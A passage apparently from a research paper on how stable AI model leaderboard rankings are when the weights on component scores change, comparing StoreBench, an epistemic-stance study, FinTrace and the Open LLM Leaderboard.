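Close scores are part of the explanation. GPT-5.4-mini led the other safety judges by 0.23 under the first policy, while DeepSeek led by 0.02 under the second. But reweighting can affect leads of similar size differently. DeepSeek leads by 0.032 in StoreBench and by 0.023 in the epistemic-stance study, both on scales with a maximum near 1. It keeps its StoreBench lead under all positive weights because it is ahead on both components that vary, but it loses its lead in the epistemic-stance study under nearly a third of weightings because it is ahead on only one.

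First place is also less secure when a leaderboard has many models. With 4,576 models, some model is likely to be just behind the leader overall and ahead of it on a few tests. The 38 per cent for the Open LLM Leaderboard would probably be lower if only eight of its models were compared.

The correlation between components is a less reliable guide to how stable a ranking is. StoreBench and the epistemic-stance study fit the expected pattern, in which higher correlations go with more stable rankings. In StoreBench, business and reliability correlate at 0.90 across the seven models, and the order is almost completely stable. In the epistemic-stance study, the change in meaning has rank correlations of only 0.10 and 0.17 with the other two shifts, and the order at the top is unstable. The other two leaderboards don't fit. In FinTrace, the scores for taking few steps and for choosing the right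 tools correlate at −0.41, because weak models stop early, but Claude Opus 4.6 does well enough on both to stay first. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, all pairs of tests correlate positively across the full set of models, but the leader still changes often.

The range of weights tested matters most when a publisher calls a ranking robust. StoreBench tried only three sets of weights, but because of dominance its top four would have held under any others. In the epistemic-stance study, DeepSeek stayed first under all four alternative sets, but a weight just outside the tested range would have put another model first. Readers need the component scores to tell these cases apart, because the leader never changed in either.

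The common test in the table is more demanding for leaderboards with fewer components. When all weightings are equally likely, a given component gets more than half of the weight in 25 per cent of draws if there are three components, but in only 0.4 per cent if there are nine. FinTrace's 1 per cent is therefore a poor guide for a user who cares mainly about one metric. For correct final answers, for example, GPT-5.4 has the highest rating, 3.00 out of 5 against 2.65 for Claude Opus 4.6.
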